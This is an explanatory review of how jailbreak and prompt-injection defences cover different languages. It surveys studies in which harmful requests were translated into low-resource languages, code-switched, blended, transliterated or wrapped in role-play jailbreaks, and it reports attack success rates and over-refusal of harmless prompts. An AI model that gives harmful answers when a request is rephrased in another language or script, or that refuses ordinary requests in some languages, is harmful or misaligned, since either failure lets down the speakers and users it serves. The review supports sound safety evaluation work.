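# Uneven safety coverage across languages in defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection

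## The defences, the languages and how coverage is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can converse in dozens of languages. Their developers add defences to stop them from helping with some requests. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Safety classifiers, also called guard models, are separate models that label prompts or responses safe or unsafe. Injection detectors are classifiers that flag text containing instructions meant to hijack a model.

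Developers build and test these defences mostly in English, and many studies find that they protect less well in other languages, especially those with little digital text. The problem drew wide attention after *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) showed that translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic raised the rate at which the requests got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Later results vary more, and some recent studies find no gap, or better protection outside English.

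### One request, several defences

Before an AI model processes a message, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is often a single token, while a Hausa word may be split into several. The same sentence therefore tends to take more tokens in Hausa than in English. Researchers call the Hausa count divided by the English count the token ratio.

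An input classifier then scores the message. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the request or sends it for a closer check. The classifier detects dangerous requests based on its training examples, which may include little Hausa. If so, it can give a dangerous request a low score and an ordinary question about drug doses a high one. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes generating artificial prompts and responses from written rules about harmless and harmful content, then varying their style and language to make a training set. The languages used in that step affect what the classifier can detect.

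If the classifier misses a harmful request, the model's refusal training should catch it. Models learn languages during pre-training, an initial stage of training on huge amounts of text, and learn to refuse in a later stage. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, attribute unsafe answers in languages other than English to a mismatch between these stages. Pre-training gives the model the ability to answer in a language, but safety training focuses on English and does too little to regulate that ability. When a model answers a harmful request in Hausa, an outside observer cannot tell why. The model may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and still not refused, as Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) point out in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*.

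To help the nurse, the assistant fetches the web page and adds its text to the model's input. Anyone who controls that page can use it to give the model instructions, so an injection detector scans the text first. Microsoft (2025) trains its detector, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques "in multiple languages". When the detector flags the text, the application has to block it or take another defensive step. The detector has to work in the page's language, which may differ from the nurse's.

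If the assistant can also take actions, such as sending an email, some systems add a guard that checks each action against the user's request. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) notes that such guards treat the request as trusted input, and that their developers trained or evaluated all of them on English benchmarks. So writing the request in Hausa could affect the guard's verdict even when the action is a line of code.

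Finally, an output classifier checks the response, which is sometimes in a different language from the request. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found that the Chinese model Qwen3-32B often answered in English when a jailbreak opened with English text, whatever the language of the request that followed. An output classifier that works only in English has a much better chance of catching those answers than answers in Hausa.

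Some developers merge these steps. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe that uses little compute screens every exchange by checking the model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text). Suspicious exchanges go to a stronger classifier that evaluates the prompt and response together.

Security engineers call this stacking "defence-in-depth". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, defines it as "multiple layers of independent safeguards". The benefit depends heavily on that independence. If each of three layers misses one attack in ten and the misses are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three miss the same attacks because they learned mostly from English, one in ten gets through. Defences that do not interpret text avoid this problem, since a file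 permission, for example, works the same way in Hausa as in English. Microsoft also uses defences of this kind, restricting which data an assistant can open and blocking known routes for leaking it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user, acting as the attacker, writes to get a model to do what its refusal training should prevent. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in material the model reads, and the user is usually the victim. Microsoft lists documents, plugin results, web pages and emails as material that can contain these instructions. Text planted on the nurse's web page might cause the assistant to report a false dose or send her private files to a stranger.

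The use of "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" varies between organisations, and even within one. Microsoft's Azure cloud service classes jailbreaks as "direct prompt injection" and calls attacks planted in content the model reads "indirect". A detection rate for "prompt injection" can therefore combine results for two quite different attacks.

The choice of language also affects jailbreaks and prompt injection differently. A jailbreaker wants to use the answer, so an attack in Zulu usually requires translation and may make the answer less accurate. In prompt injection, only the model needs to understand the planted instructions. The victim may not speak the language and may never see the text, since attackers can hide it from human readers.

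### Attackers and ordinary speakers

Deng and colleagues separate "intentional" from "unintentional" cases. An attacker can try languages until one works, while an ordinary speaker knows one or two and gets whatever protection exists in those.

A speaker of one language and an attacker who can try several need different statistics. Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages, then tested them on the mid-2023 version of GPT-4. On average, 5.96% of the responses were unsafe. When the researchers counted a request as successful if it drew an unsafe response in any of the languages, the figure rose to 27.30%. The average is closer to what a speaker encounters, though it hides differences between languages. A patient attacker with a translation service can achieve something closer to the higher figure.

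Even the lower figure needs some care, because every request in that test is harmful and "unintentional" means only that the testers added no jailbreak text. The label poorly describes someone who asks in Bengali how to commit fraud. It fits better when the person asking is also the person at risk, as in the question about self-harm that Deng and colleagues open with.

Speakers can also be harmed when nobody makes a harmful request. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites a model that presented toxic local products as safe for humans in Hausa. Such failures matter more as adoption grows. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, describes health, legal and government services in Nigeria, Ghana and Senegal that are adding the most capable models to their systems. Lemofouet and colleagues add that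 code-switching, using two or more languages within one message or sentence, is common in Africa. A defence that treated mixed language as a sign of attack would therefore block ordinary messages.

### Which languages count as low-resource

Researchers sort languages by how much digital text exists for training, often measured by a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and a major source of training data. A language is high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource if it is between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%. In the list that Aziz and colleagues use, the high tier includes English, German, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. The middle tier includes Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Thai, and the low tier includes Swahili, Amharic, Burmese and Yoruba.

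The tiers are a poor guide to how many people speak a language. Deng and colleagues rated Bengali low-resource while listing it as having 285 million native speakers. The tiers can also change. When Yoo and colleagues applied the same cut-offs to a crawl from November 2024, Bengali came out medium-resource.

Other studies classify languages differently. Yong and colleagues used a taxonomy that also considers labelled data, which makes Arabic and Hindi high-resource and Bengali mid-resource. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) puts Arabic in the high tier but Hindi in the medium one. Two papers that report results for "low-resource languages" may therefore have tested different languages. For example, two studies that tested GPT-4 in 2023 had no low-resource language in common. Deng and colleagues' main test used Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, while Yong and colleagues used Zulu,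 Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani.

The share is a rough measurement. Common Crawl (2024) runs each HTML page through a detector that can identify 160 of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. It counts each page under its primary language, so a page that mixes Hindi and English adds to only one of them. Detectors also make mistakes. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight popular detectors on web text that native speakers had labelled in 109 language varieties. They concluded that earlier evaluations overestimate accuracy on web text for many languages. Ortiz Suarez (2024) also acknowledges, in *Expanding the Language and Cultural Coverage of Common Crawl*, that the archive's data "has always been biased towards English content".

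Even a perfect count of the archive would not show what a particular model was trained on. Aziz and colleagues use the share because developers rarely publish their training mixtures. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Qwen3, which was developed by a Chinese laboratory, was trained on more Chinese than the archive would suggest. The share also doesn't measure quality, and Nicholas and Bhatia report that web text in smaller languages is more often pornographic or nonsensical. Finally, the share covers all text in a language rather than just examples of refusing harmful requests in it, which are presumably closer to what matters for safety.

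### Misses and false alarms

Imagine a tester who writes 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of two languages. The tester gives them all to a model, and separately runs them through a safety classifier. These are invented results:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| **100 harmful prompts** | | |
| Model refuses | 90 | 55 |
| Model gives a harmful response | 8 | 25 |
| Model gives a garbled or irrelevant response | 2 | 20 |
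| Classifier flags the prompt | 70 | 96 |
| **100 harmless prompts** | | |
| Model refuses | 4 | 10 |
| Classifier flags the prompt | 5 | 44 |

The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful response, which is 8% in Language A and 25% in Language B. The *harmful refusal rate* is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, which is 90% in Language A and 55% in Language B. The remaining 20% of responses in Language B are incidental non-assistance, meaning they are useless but not refusals. Deng and colleagues label such responses "invalid". Counting every non-refusal as a failure gives a failure rate of 45% for Language B, while counting only harmful responses gives 25%. A model that writes a language badly can also look safer than its refusal training has made it.

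The *harmless refusal rate* is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, here 4% and 10%. Testers need it because a model that refused everything would have a perfect harmful refusal rate. Researchers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's output, to sort the responses into these categories. The measurement then also depends on how well the judge handles the language.

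The classifier needs its own measures:

- *Recall* is the share of harmful prompts that it flags: 70% in A, 96% in B.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless prompts that it flags: 5% in A, 44% in B.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful: 70 of 75 in A (93%), 96 of 140 in B (69%).

*F1* combines precision and recall into one number through their harmonic mean:

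$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The classifier's F1 score is 0.80 in both languages, even though it fails in opposite ways. In Language A, it misses 30 out of 100 harmful prompts. In Language B, it misses only four out of 100, but it would block nearly half of speakers' harmless questions.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, call these failures under-protection and over-flagging, and argue that both come from judging a message by its vocabulary and surface form. They warn against fixing one without measuring the other. A lower threshold in Language A would catch more harm but also flag more harmless speech. Some researchers therefore report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which does not depend on a threshold. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly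 chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A false-positive rate on its own can be badly misleading, because a classifier that cannot process a language at all, and so flags nothing in it, has a rate of zero. Sabadin and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real systems, where the language a system handled worst could look the most fairly treated when they considered only false positives.

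Precision and F1 also depend on the share of prompts that are harmful, which is half in the table. If only one in a hundred were harmful, precision in Language A would drop from 93% to about 12%, even with the same classifier and the same error rates. F1 scores from benchmarks with different shares of harmful prompts are therefore not directly comparable.

Pooling languages can also hide a high refusal rate for harmless queries in one language. Anthropic reports that its newer classifier system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to one of its models, a single figure for all languages. The overall rate would be the same if one harmless query in a thousand were in Language B and the system refused half of those and no others.

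## Refusal tests with translated requests

The most common test of refusal training across languages starts with a harmful request that a model refuses in English. The tester translates the request, sends it to the same model and grades the answer. If the translation keeps the meaning, a harmful answer means that the model behaves differently in the second language. Most testers take their requests from public English collections, such as the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench or the 200 standard requests in HarmBench. The results depend heavily on the translator, the grader and the rule for counting successes.

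### The 79% figure

For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to put AdvBench into 12 languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated its answers back into English and sorted them by hand. An answer in which GPT-4 professed not to understand the language counted as a refusal. Some of their results, in percent:

| Language of the request | Harmful response | Refusal | Unclear |
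|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Any of these four | 79.0 | | |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Mandarin | 2.7 | 96.0 | 1.4 |
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |

For 79% of the requests, GPT-4 gave a harmful response in at least one of the four low-resource languages. The average for a single language was 35%, and none reached 79%.

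Extra attempts can produce a high number on their own. Suppose that a request has a 40% chance of succeeding in each of three languages, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that it fails in all three is 0.6³, or about 22%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is

$$1 - 0.6^3 \approx 78\%.$$

The model is no less safe in any of the languages than it was before, but the attacker has had three tries. The same formula gives 84% for the four real rates, slightly more than the 79% that Yong and colleagues observed, so attacks in different languages must have failed on some of the same requests.

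The 79% rate fits an attacker who can try all four languages, but comparing it with the 1% for English is unfair because English had only one try. Zulu's 53% is a fairer comparison, and the gap is still very large. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) similarly warns that when tests try several jailbreak texts on each request, the cumulative rate reflects the extra attempts, and no single attempt has become more effective.

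Later papers often omit the condition. Sabadin and colleagues cite the rise from under 1% to 79% as the effect of translating into low-resource languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) compares the 79% with its own small test of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, which gave unsafe responses to 35 of 375 requests (9.3%) across five languages other than English. The paper calls the difference consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. But the 9.3% is an average over single languages, and the comparable GPT-4 figure is 35%. Even those two figures come from different models and different sets of languages. In Bengali, which both tests included, the rate was only slightly lower for Llama (10.7%) than for GPT-4 (13.3%).

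GPT-4 refused fewer than one in twenty of the Hmong requests, and Hmong scored below Zulu only because two-thirds of the answers were unclear (last column of the table). Often GPT-4 identified the language or translated the request into English instead of answering it, so it failed to help by accident rather than by refusing.

### MultiJail

Deng and colleagues ran their tests in the same months. They began with a pilot, using Google Translate to put 15 harmful prompts into 30 languages and sending them to GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT. The average rate of unsafe responses was about 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones.

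Fifteen prompts are very few, and OpenAI's testers had written them to get past safeguards. For the main test, Deng and colleagues added 300 requests from an Anthropic collection. The 315 requests and their translations by native speakers form MultiJail, a dataset of 3,150 prompts in ten languages that other researchers still use. A second group of native speakers checked a sample of the translations. Google Translate turned the models' answers into English, and GPT-4 graded all the answers, including its own. In the pilot, GPT-4's grades had agreed closely with those of human graders (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

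Both models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the English requests. The rates rose as resources fell:

| | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

Low-resource languages thus drew about three times as many unsafe answers as high-resource ones. The increase is much smaller than in the AdvBench test, although both teams used the same version of GPT-4. The choice of languages seems to explain most of the difference, since MultiJail did not include Zulu and Scots Gaelic, where GPT-4 did worst in the AdvBench test. The two tests gave similar rates for the languages they shared, even though the teams used different requests, translators and graders. The rate of unsafe answers was 13.3% in the AdvBench test and 12.7% in MultiJail for Bengali, 2.7% and 3.5% for Mandarin, and 0.6% and 2.5% for Italian.

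Deng and colleagues also placed each translated request after AIM, a popular English jailbreak text based on role-play. With AIM, GPT-4's unsafe rate was 28% for English requests and averaged 41% for the other languages. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 72% and 81%. The differences between high- and low-resource languages mostly disappeared. Deng and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak text dominates the model's decision, so the language of the request matters less.

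### Plain requests since 2023

The clearest sign of improvement comes from comparing two OpenAI models on the same benchmark, AdvBench. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. Its unsafe rate in Bengali was 0.8%, compared with 13.3% for GPT-4 two years earlier. In Swahili and Telugu, it was zero. AdvBench's age may explain some of the improvement, since developers can train on a public benchmark. On HarmBench, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 8% of the Bengali requests and 4% of the English ones.

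Atil and colleagues tested six models in ten languages. GPT-4o graded the answers in their original language. Native speakers labelled 100 answers per language as a check, except in Swahili, for which the team had not yet found a speaker. On plain HarmBench requests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stayed between 1.5% and 6% in every language, and English was tied for its worst. The open-weight models did much worse outside English:

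- Llama 3.1 8B went from 6% in English to 54% in Bengali.
- Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model in the same family, went from 13.5% in English to 49.5% in Telugu.
- Qwen2.5 14B went from 2% in English to 39.5% in Swahili.

Other tests of open-weight models had similar results. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports results for 572 translated requests in each of 14 languages. WildGuard, a safety classifier, graded the models' responses after they were translated into English. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of the requests and Qwen2.5 7B with 74.9%. In one test in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated requests succeeded against four open models 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals.

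The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Atil and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 8B at 54% in Bengali, while *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* measured it at 10.7%. The two tests used different requests and different graders. GPT-4o graded the first, and a classifier with one billion parameters, chosen because it runs on a student laptop, graded the second. Any rate quoted for Llama in Bengali therefore needs the name of the test alongside it.

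In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found that translation alone had little effect on commercial models. They tested seven models from the ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok families, mostly released in 2024 and early 2025, in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. They translated the MultiJail requests with Google Translate, translated them back, and kept the 47 that were best preserved. They graded the answers by hand.

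English had the lowest harmful response rate for every model, but only DeepSeek exceeded 10% in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. The differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089), but with fewer than 50 requests per language, the test could easily miss a real difference of several points.

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that single translated requests have become mostly ineffective. As evidence of the change, they cite a rate of 83.49% for GPT-3.5 in Swahili from Deng and colleagues. That figure fits the results for requests with the AIM jailbreak added. It cannot come from plain requests, because GPT-3.5 averaged 14.92% on those across the three low-resource languages and 28.25% in Bengali, which leaves at most 16.5% for Swahili. Marx and Dunaiski are therefore comparing requests with a jailbreak to requests without one.

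The Zulu results support their conclusion better. In 2023, GPT-4 gave harmful responses to 53% of the Zulu requests. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did so for less than 10%, though on a different set of requests.

### Counting only requests answered safely in English

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, reports far higher rates. He tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages, many more than the other studies cover. Some models give unsafe answers in English too, and a raw unsafe rate in Hausa would blame translation for those. Migone therefore counts only the requests that drew a safe answer in English:

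$$\text{bypass rate} = \frac{\text{safe in English and unsafe in the other language}}{\text{safe in English}}$$

The mean bypass rate ranged from 21.9% for the best model to 44.4% for the worst.

In an invented example, model A gives unsafe answers to 10 of 100 requests in English and to 40 of them in Hausa, including eight of the original ten. Its bypass rate is 36%, because 32 of the 90 requests it answered safely in English got unsafe answers in Hausa. Model B gives unsafe answers to 50 requests in English and 60 in Hausa, with 45 in common, so its bypass rate is 15 out of 50, or 30%. Model B has the better score even though it gives more unsafe answers in both languages. The metric measures only how often translation turns a safe answer into an unsafe one, so a reader also needs the English rate to judge how safe a model is.

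The metric doesn't rank models reliably either. Migone calculated it with three conditioning schemes, all meant to estimate the same quantity from the same responses, and nine of the ten models changed rank. The choice of which requests to include could cause such changes. A tester could keep every request that a given model answered safely in English, or only those that all ten models answered safely. The second choice would probably favour obviously harmful requests, and models may differ in how well they handle those. A buyer should therefore put little weight on a model's rank by this metric.

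Relying on a single English answer is also a problem because a model may refuse a borderline request on one attempt and answer it on the next. If it happens to refuse in English and answer in Hausa, the metric counts a bypass, though asking twice in English might also have produced one refusal and one answer. Repeating the English requests would show how often the model switches between the two.

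Migone is a vice-president at Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data and so has a commercial interest in the gap. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the study. The requests came from AdvBench, MultiJail, HarmBench and two other collections. Commercial software translated them, and people checked samples. An automated grader scored more than 210,000 answers, or about 266 for each model in each language. Welo Data reports that the grader agreed closely with human experts, but does not break this agreement down by language or name the ten models.

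In that version, the odds of an unsafe answer were 60–90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. A later press release from Welo Data (2026) adds that unsafe answers about hate and discrimination rose from below 10% in English to 40–50% in several low-resource languages. In some models, the unsafe rate rose by 20 to 25 percentage points outside English, while others had only a small gap because they were unsafe in every language.

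Migone cautions that the ranking of language families is confounded by the quality of machine translation in each. But the differences between models within that pattern remained after every control he applied. All the models in the company's test received identical prompts, so bad translation alone is unlikely to explain why some performed so much better than others.

His rates are hard to reconcile with the low rates Marx and Dunaiski found for single requests. His languages include many with less digital text than Afrikaans or Kiswahili, his sample may include weaker models, and the grader could be stricter. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation matters most without the models' names.

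### Translation combined with jailbreaks

Attackers can also translate a jailbreak, and here English often loses its advantage. Atil and colleagues tried two methods. One recasts the request as formal logic, and the other surrounds it with an adversarial prompt that its inventors optimised against GPT-4o. Averaging their HarmBench results over the six models gives these unsafe rates:

| | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
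|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7% | 27% | 24% | 32% |
| Formal logic | 58% | 42% | 39% | 29% |
| Adversarial prompt | 59% | 71% | 68% | 54% |

The logic method reverses the usual trend, making high-resource languages relatively more vulnerable. Atil and colleagues write that jailbreaks in general do this, but with the adversarial prompt, Bengali and Swahili are still worse than English, and only Telugu is better.

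The averages also hide opposite patterns in different models. The adversarial prompt succeeded against Qwen2.5 7B 99% of the time in English but 58% in Telugu. The model's weak Telugu may have protected it, because a complicated prompt works only if the model can follow it. GPT-4o's rate rose from 15% in English to 82% in Bengali, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0% in English to 47.5% in Swahili. Each had looked about equally safe in every language when the requests were plain, so a test with plain requests can miss most of the gap between languages in strong models.

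The team also tested two defences, a prompt that has the model check for harmful content and a small classifier that reads the finished answer. They found that such simple defences can be effective, but the benefit depends on the model and the language.

Marx and Dunaiski spread the attack over several turns of conversation. They started from a public collection of 537 English conversations in which human testers had broken a model's safeguards, and kept the 55 that survived machine translation best. A program then sent each user message in order, whatever the model had answered. Afterwards, native speakers corrected the opening message and carried on the conversation themselves, adapting to the model's answers for up to ten messages. These are the shares of conversations that ended in a harmful response:

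| | Machine-translated script | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |
| Published average | 59.8% | 75.8% |

In the scripted runs, English was the least safe language. This may be partly because the conversations selected had all already worked in English. The models also gave more irrelevant and garbled answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu, which Marx and Dunaiski attribute to poor translation rather than stronger safeguards.

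They read the rise from 59.8% to 75.8% as evidence that translation quality limits these attacks. Their design cannot isolate that effect, because the native speakers changed the conversation as well as the wording. English needed no translation, yet its rate rose by 15 points, more than the 11.5-point average for the four African languages.

The scripted percentages also correspond to 55 conversations with each of seven models, while the native speakers talked to only three models. Those three did not include Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the lowest rates in the scripted test. Kiswahili also counts for less in the published native-speaker average, because it had one speaker and the other four languages had three each. Weighting the five languages equally lowers that average from 75.8% to 72.1%.

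The results depended heavily on the speaker. One isiZulu speaker succeeded in 29% of conversations and another in 79%. That 50-point difference is larger than the difference between any two languages in the table, so a study with one or two speakers per language could easily mistake an attacker's skill for a weakness in the safeguard. The speakers also judged for themselves when a conversation had turned harmful, which may have added to the difference.

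### From behaviour to cause

A test may record that a model refused a request in English and answered it in Zulu without revealing the cause. An attacker or a Zulu speaker may not need to know the cause, but a developer who wants to fix the problem does. The model may have failed to recognise the harm or to act on it, the translation may have made the request sound milder, or the grader may have misjudged the answer. Yong and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment shows how translation gets past the safeguards but not why. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* likewise acknowledges that its test cannot determine how many of the unsafe answers came from translation errors, grading errors, limited pre-training or cultural framing.

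The direction of the gap can't settle the question either, because it varies between models. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were less safe in English.

Translated requests may also differ from what speakers would write themselves. *How I Aligned Your Model* compares direct translations with versions adapted to the local culture. In a sample of eight languages, adaptation raised the attack success rate for Apertus-8B in every language but lowered it in most languages for the other three models. A test that uses only direct translations could therefore overstate or understate the risk from local users, depending on the model.

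Testing harmless requests as well helps to narrow down the explanation for differences between languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports tests of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same items in English and 11 other languages, with Google's Gemma 3 12B as the grader. One model's refusals of harmful requests fell from 94% in English to 74% in Turkish. The other model refused harmful requests at much the same rate in every language, so its problem would not have shown up in a test with only harmful requests, but its refusals of safe requests rose from 6.4% in English to between 13% and 24% in the other languages.

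The language of the answer also affects the attack success rate. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in Indian languages, tested Punjabi requests about illegal activities. When it required the model to answer in English, the average attack success rate rose from 68.9% to 82.2%. The requests were in Punjabi both times, so some of the apparent safety had come from the model's difficulty in writing a useful answer. Testers who changed only the language of the request would have attributed that safety to refusal training.

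## Refusal tests with mixed-language and respelled requests

Many bilingual people mix their languages when they write. A Hindi speaker might text a friend "kal meri doctor ke saath appointment hai" ("I have a doctor's appointment tomorrow"), which puts two English words into a Hindi sentence and spells the Hindi in Latin letters. Many Arabic speakers also write Arabic in Latin letters, a style called Arabizi. *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (2024) describes it as popular on social media and in chat.

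Models can usually understand mixed-language and respelled requests because their pre-training data includes informal text from the web. But Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) point out in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* that safety training typically uses standard spellings. A model may therefore understand a harmful request that shares few words with the examples used to train it to refuse.

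Researchers have tested four kinds of text:

| Kind | What it is | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Code-switching | Two languages in one sentence | Kal meri doctor ke saath appointment hai |
| Blending | Many languages in one sentence | Morgen tengo un appointment chez le dottore |
| Transliteration | One language in another's script | Zavtra u menya priyom u vracha (Russian) |
| Translationese | Text that reads like a literal translation | Tomorrow have I an appointment by the doctor |

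Everyday writing can combine these. The Hindi message above is both code-switched and transliterated.

### The first measurements

Song, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Blending*, started with 120 harmful questions and translated each word into a language picked at random from a set of two to six. They kept a blend only if its translation back into English stayed close to the original meaning. They also told the model to answer in the same mixture. Perspective API, a tool that scores text for toxicity, then judged the answers after translation into English. These are some of the rates of unsafe answers:

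| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.7% | 0% |
| Chinese | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Worst of 12 single languages | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| English and Chinese mixed | 30.0% | 4.2% |
| Worst blend | 67.2% | 40.3% |

Later papers quote the figures in the last row, though Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the second to GPT-4 instead of GPT-4o. The worst blend for GPT-3.5 combined Vietnamese, Finnish, Korean and Hebrew, and the worst for GPT-4o combined Thai, Danish, Hungarian and Arabic. Each figure is the highest result from about 50 blends. GPT-4o's average was just over 22%, and with only 120 questions, the highest of 50 blends could reach about 30% by chance even if all were equally effective.

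English mixed with Chinese is much closer to how people write, and for GPT-4o it was barely worse than Chinese alone. Song and colleagues found that both the mixed questions and the mixed answers contributed to the effect, but few ordinary users would ask for an answer in four languages.

Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, had GPT-4o merge the ten language versions of each MultiJail request into one prompt. The average prompt contained about eight languages. GPT-4o also graded the answers. The attack success rates were:

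| | English | Javanese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15.4% | 19.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 21.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3% | 28.6% | 33.6% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 20.5% | 41.1% | 46.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1% | 37.2% | 43.2% |

Mixing languages raised the rate well above the rate for English requests in every model except Claude, but only 5 to 11 points above the rate for Javanese requests. Yoo, Yang and Lee suspect that Claude had been trained on many of these requests, since most of them came from Anthropic.

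The paper's abstract reports "46.7% more attacks" than in English, which does not match the table, where the average rate more than doubles, from 14% to 30%. Qwen's rate for mixed prompts is 46.7%, so the abstract may have used that figure by mistake.

Yoo, Yang and Lee found that attack success kept rising as they added languages, up to ten, while Song and colleagues found that it peaked at around four. With more than five languages, GPT-3.5 sometimes translated the question into English instead of answering it.

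### Minionese

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, compared different kinds of text on the same requests. They took 385 harmful requests from AdvBench and wrote a harmless counterpart for each by replacing the harmful phrase. They then produced four versions of every request in each of 18 languages: a plain translation, a code-switched version, a transliteration and a translationese version. The languages fall into four tiers:

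- **Tier 1:** English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French
- **Tier 2:** Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese
- **Tier 3:** Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili
- **Tier 4:** Yoruba, Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Guarani and Javanese

The tests covered three small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. WildGuard graded the answers after they were translated into English. Any coherent answer that WildGuard did not class as a refusal counted as a successful attack.

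*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of African languages, suggests how much this rule can inflate the rates. It puts answers that are neither refusals nor harmful into a separate category, "deflected". GPT-3.5 refused 56% of the English prompts and only 18% of those in African languages, but its rate of harmful answers hardly changed (40% and 38%), while deflections rose from 4% to 44%. Under the Minionese rule, its attack success rate in African languages would have been 82%.

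**Plain translation.** Translated requests succeeded against Llama about 8% of the time on average in Tier 1 and nearly 80% in Tier 4, with rates of 97% or more in Yoruba, Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The Tier 4 averages for Qwen and Aya were about 55% and 35%. Ifebi and colleagues report a sharp change between Tiers 2 and 3. Counting each language and kind of text as one combination, Llama mostly refused in 75% of the Tier 2 combinations but 31% of those in Tier 3. Each of these tiers has four languages, so the results depend heavily on which languages were chosen. Swahili requests succeeded unusually often for their tier (95% against Aya), while plain Hindi requests succeeded against Llama only 15% of the time.

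For the translationese version, the researchers translated each request into the target language, back into English and into the target language again. This raised Aya's rate in Korean from 14% to 51% and Llama's in Hindi from 15% to 48%. They suggest that the new phrasing makes the harm harder to detect. But each extra translation can also soften the request.

**Transliteration.** Writing Korean in Latin letters produced rates of 98% on Aya and 99% on Llama. Llama's rates were 97% for Chinese and 99% for Hindi. For languages that already use Latin letters, the rates often fell to almost zero. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the effect of transliteration depends on a language's script, not its resource level.

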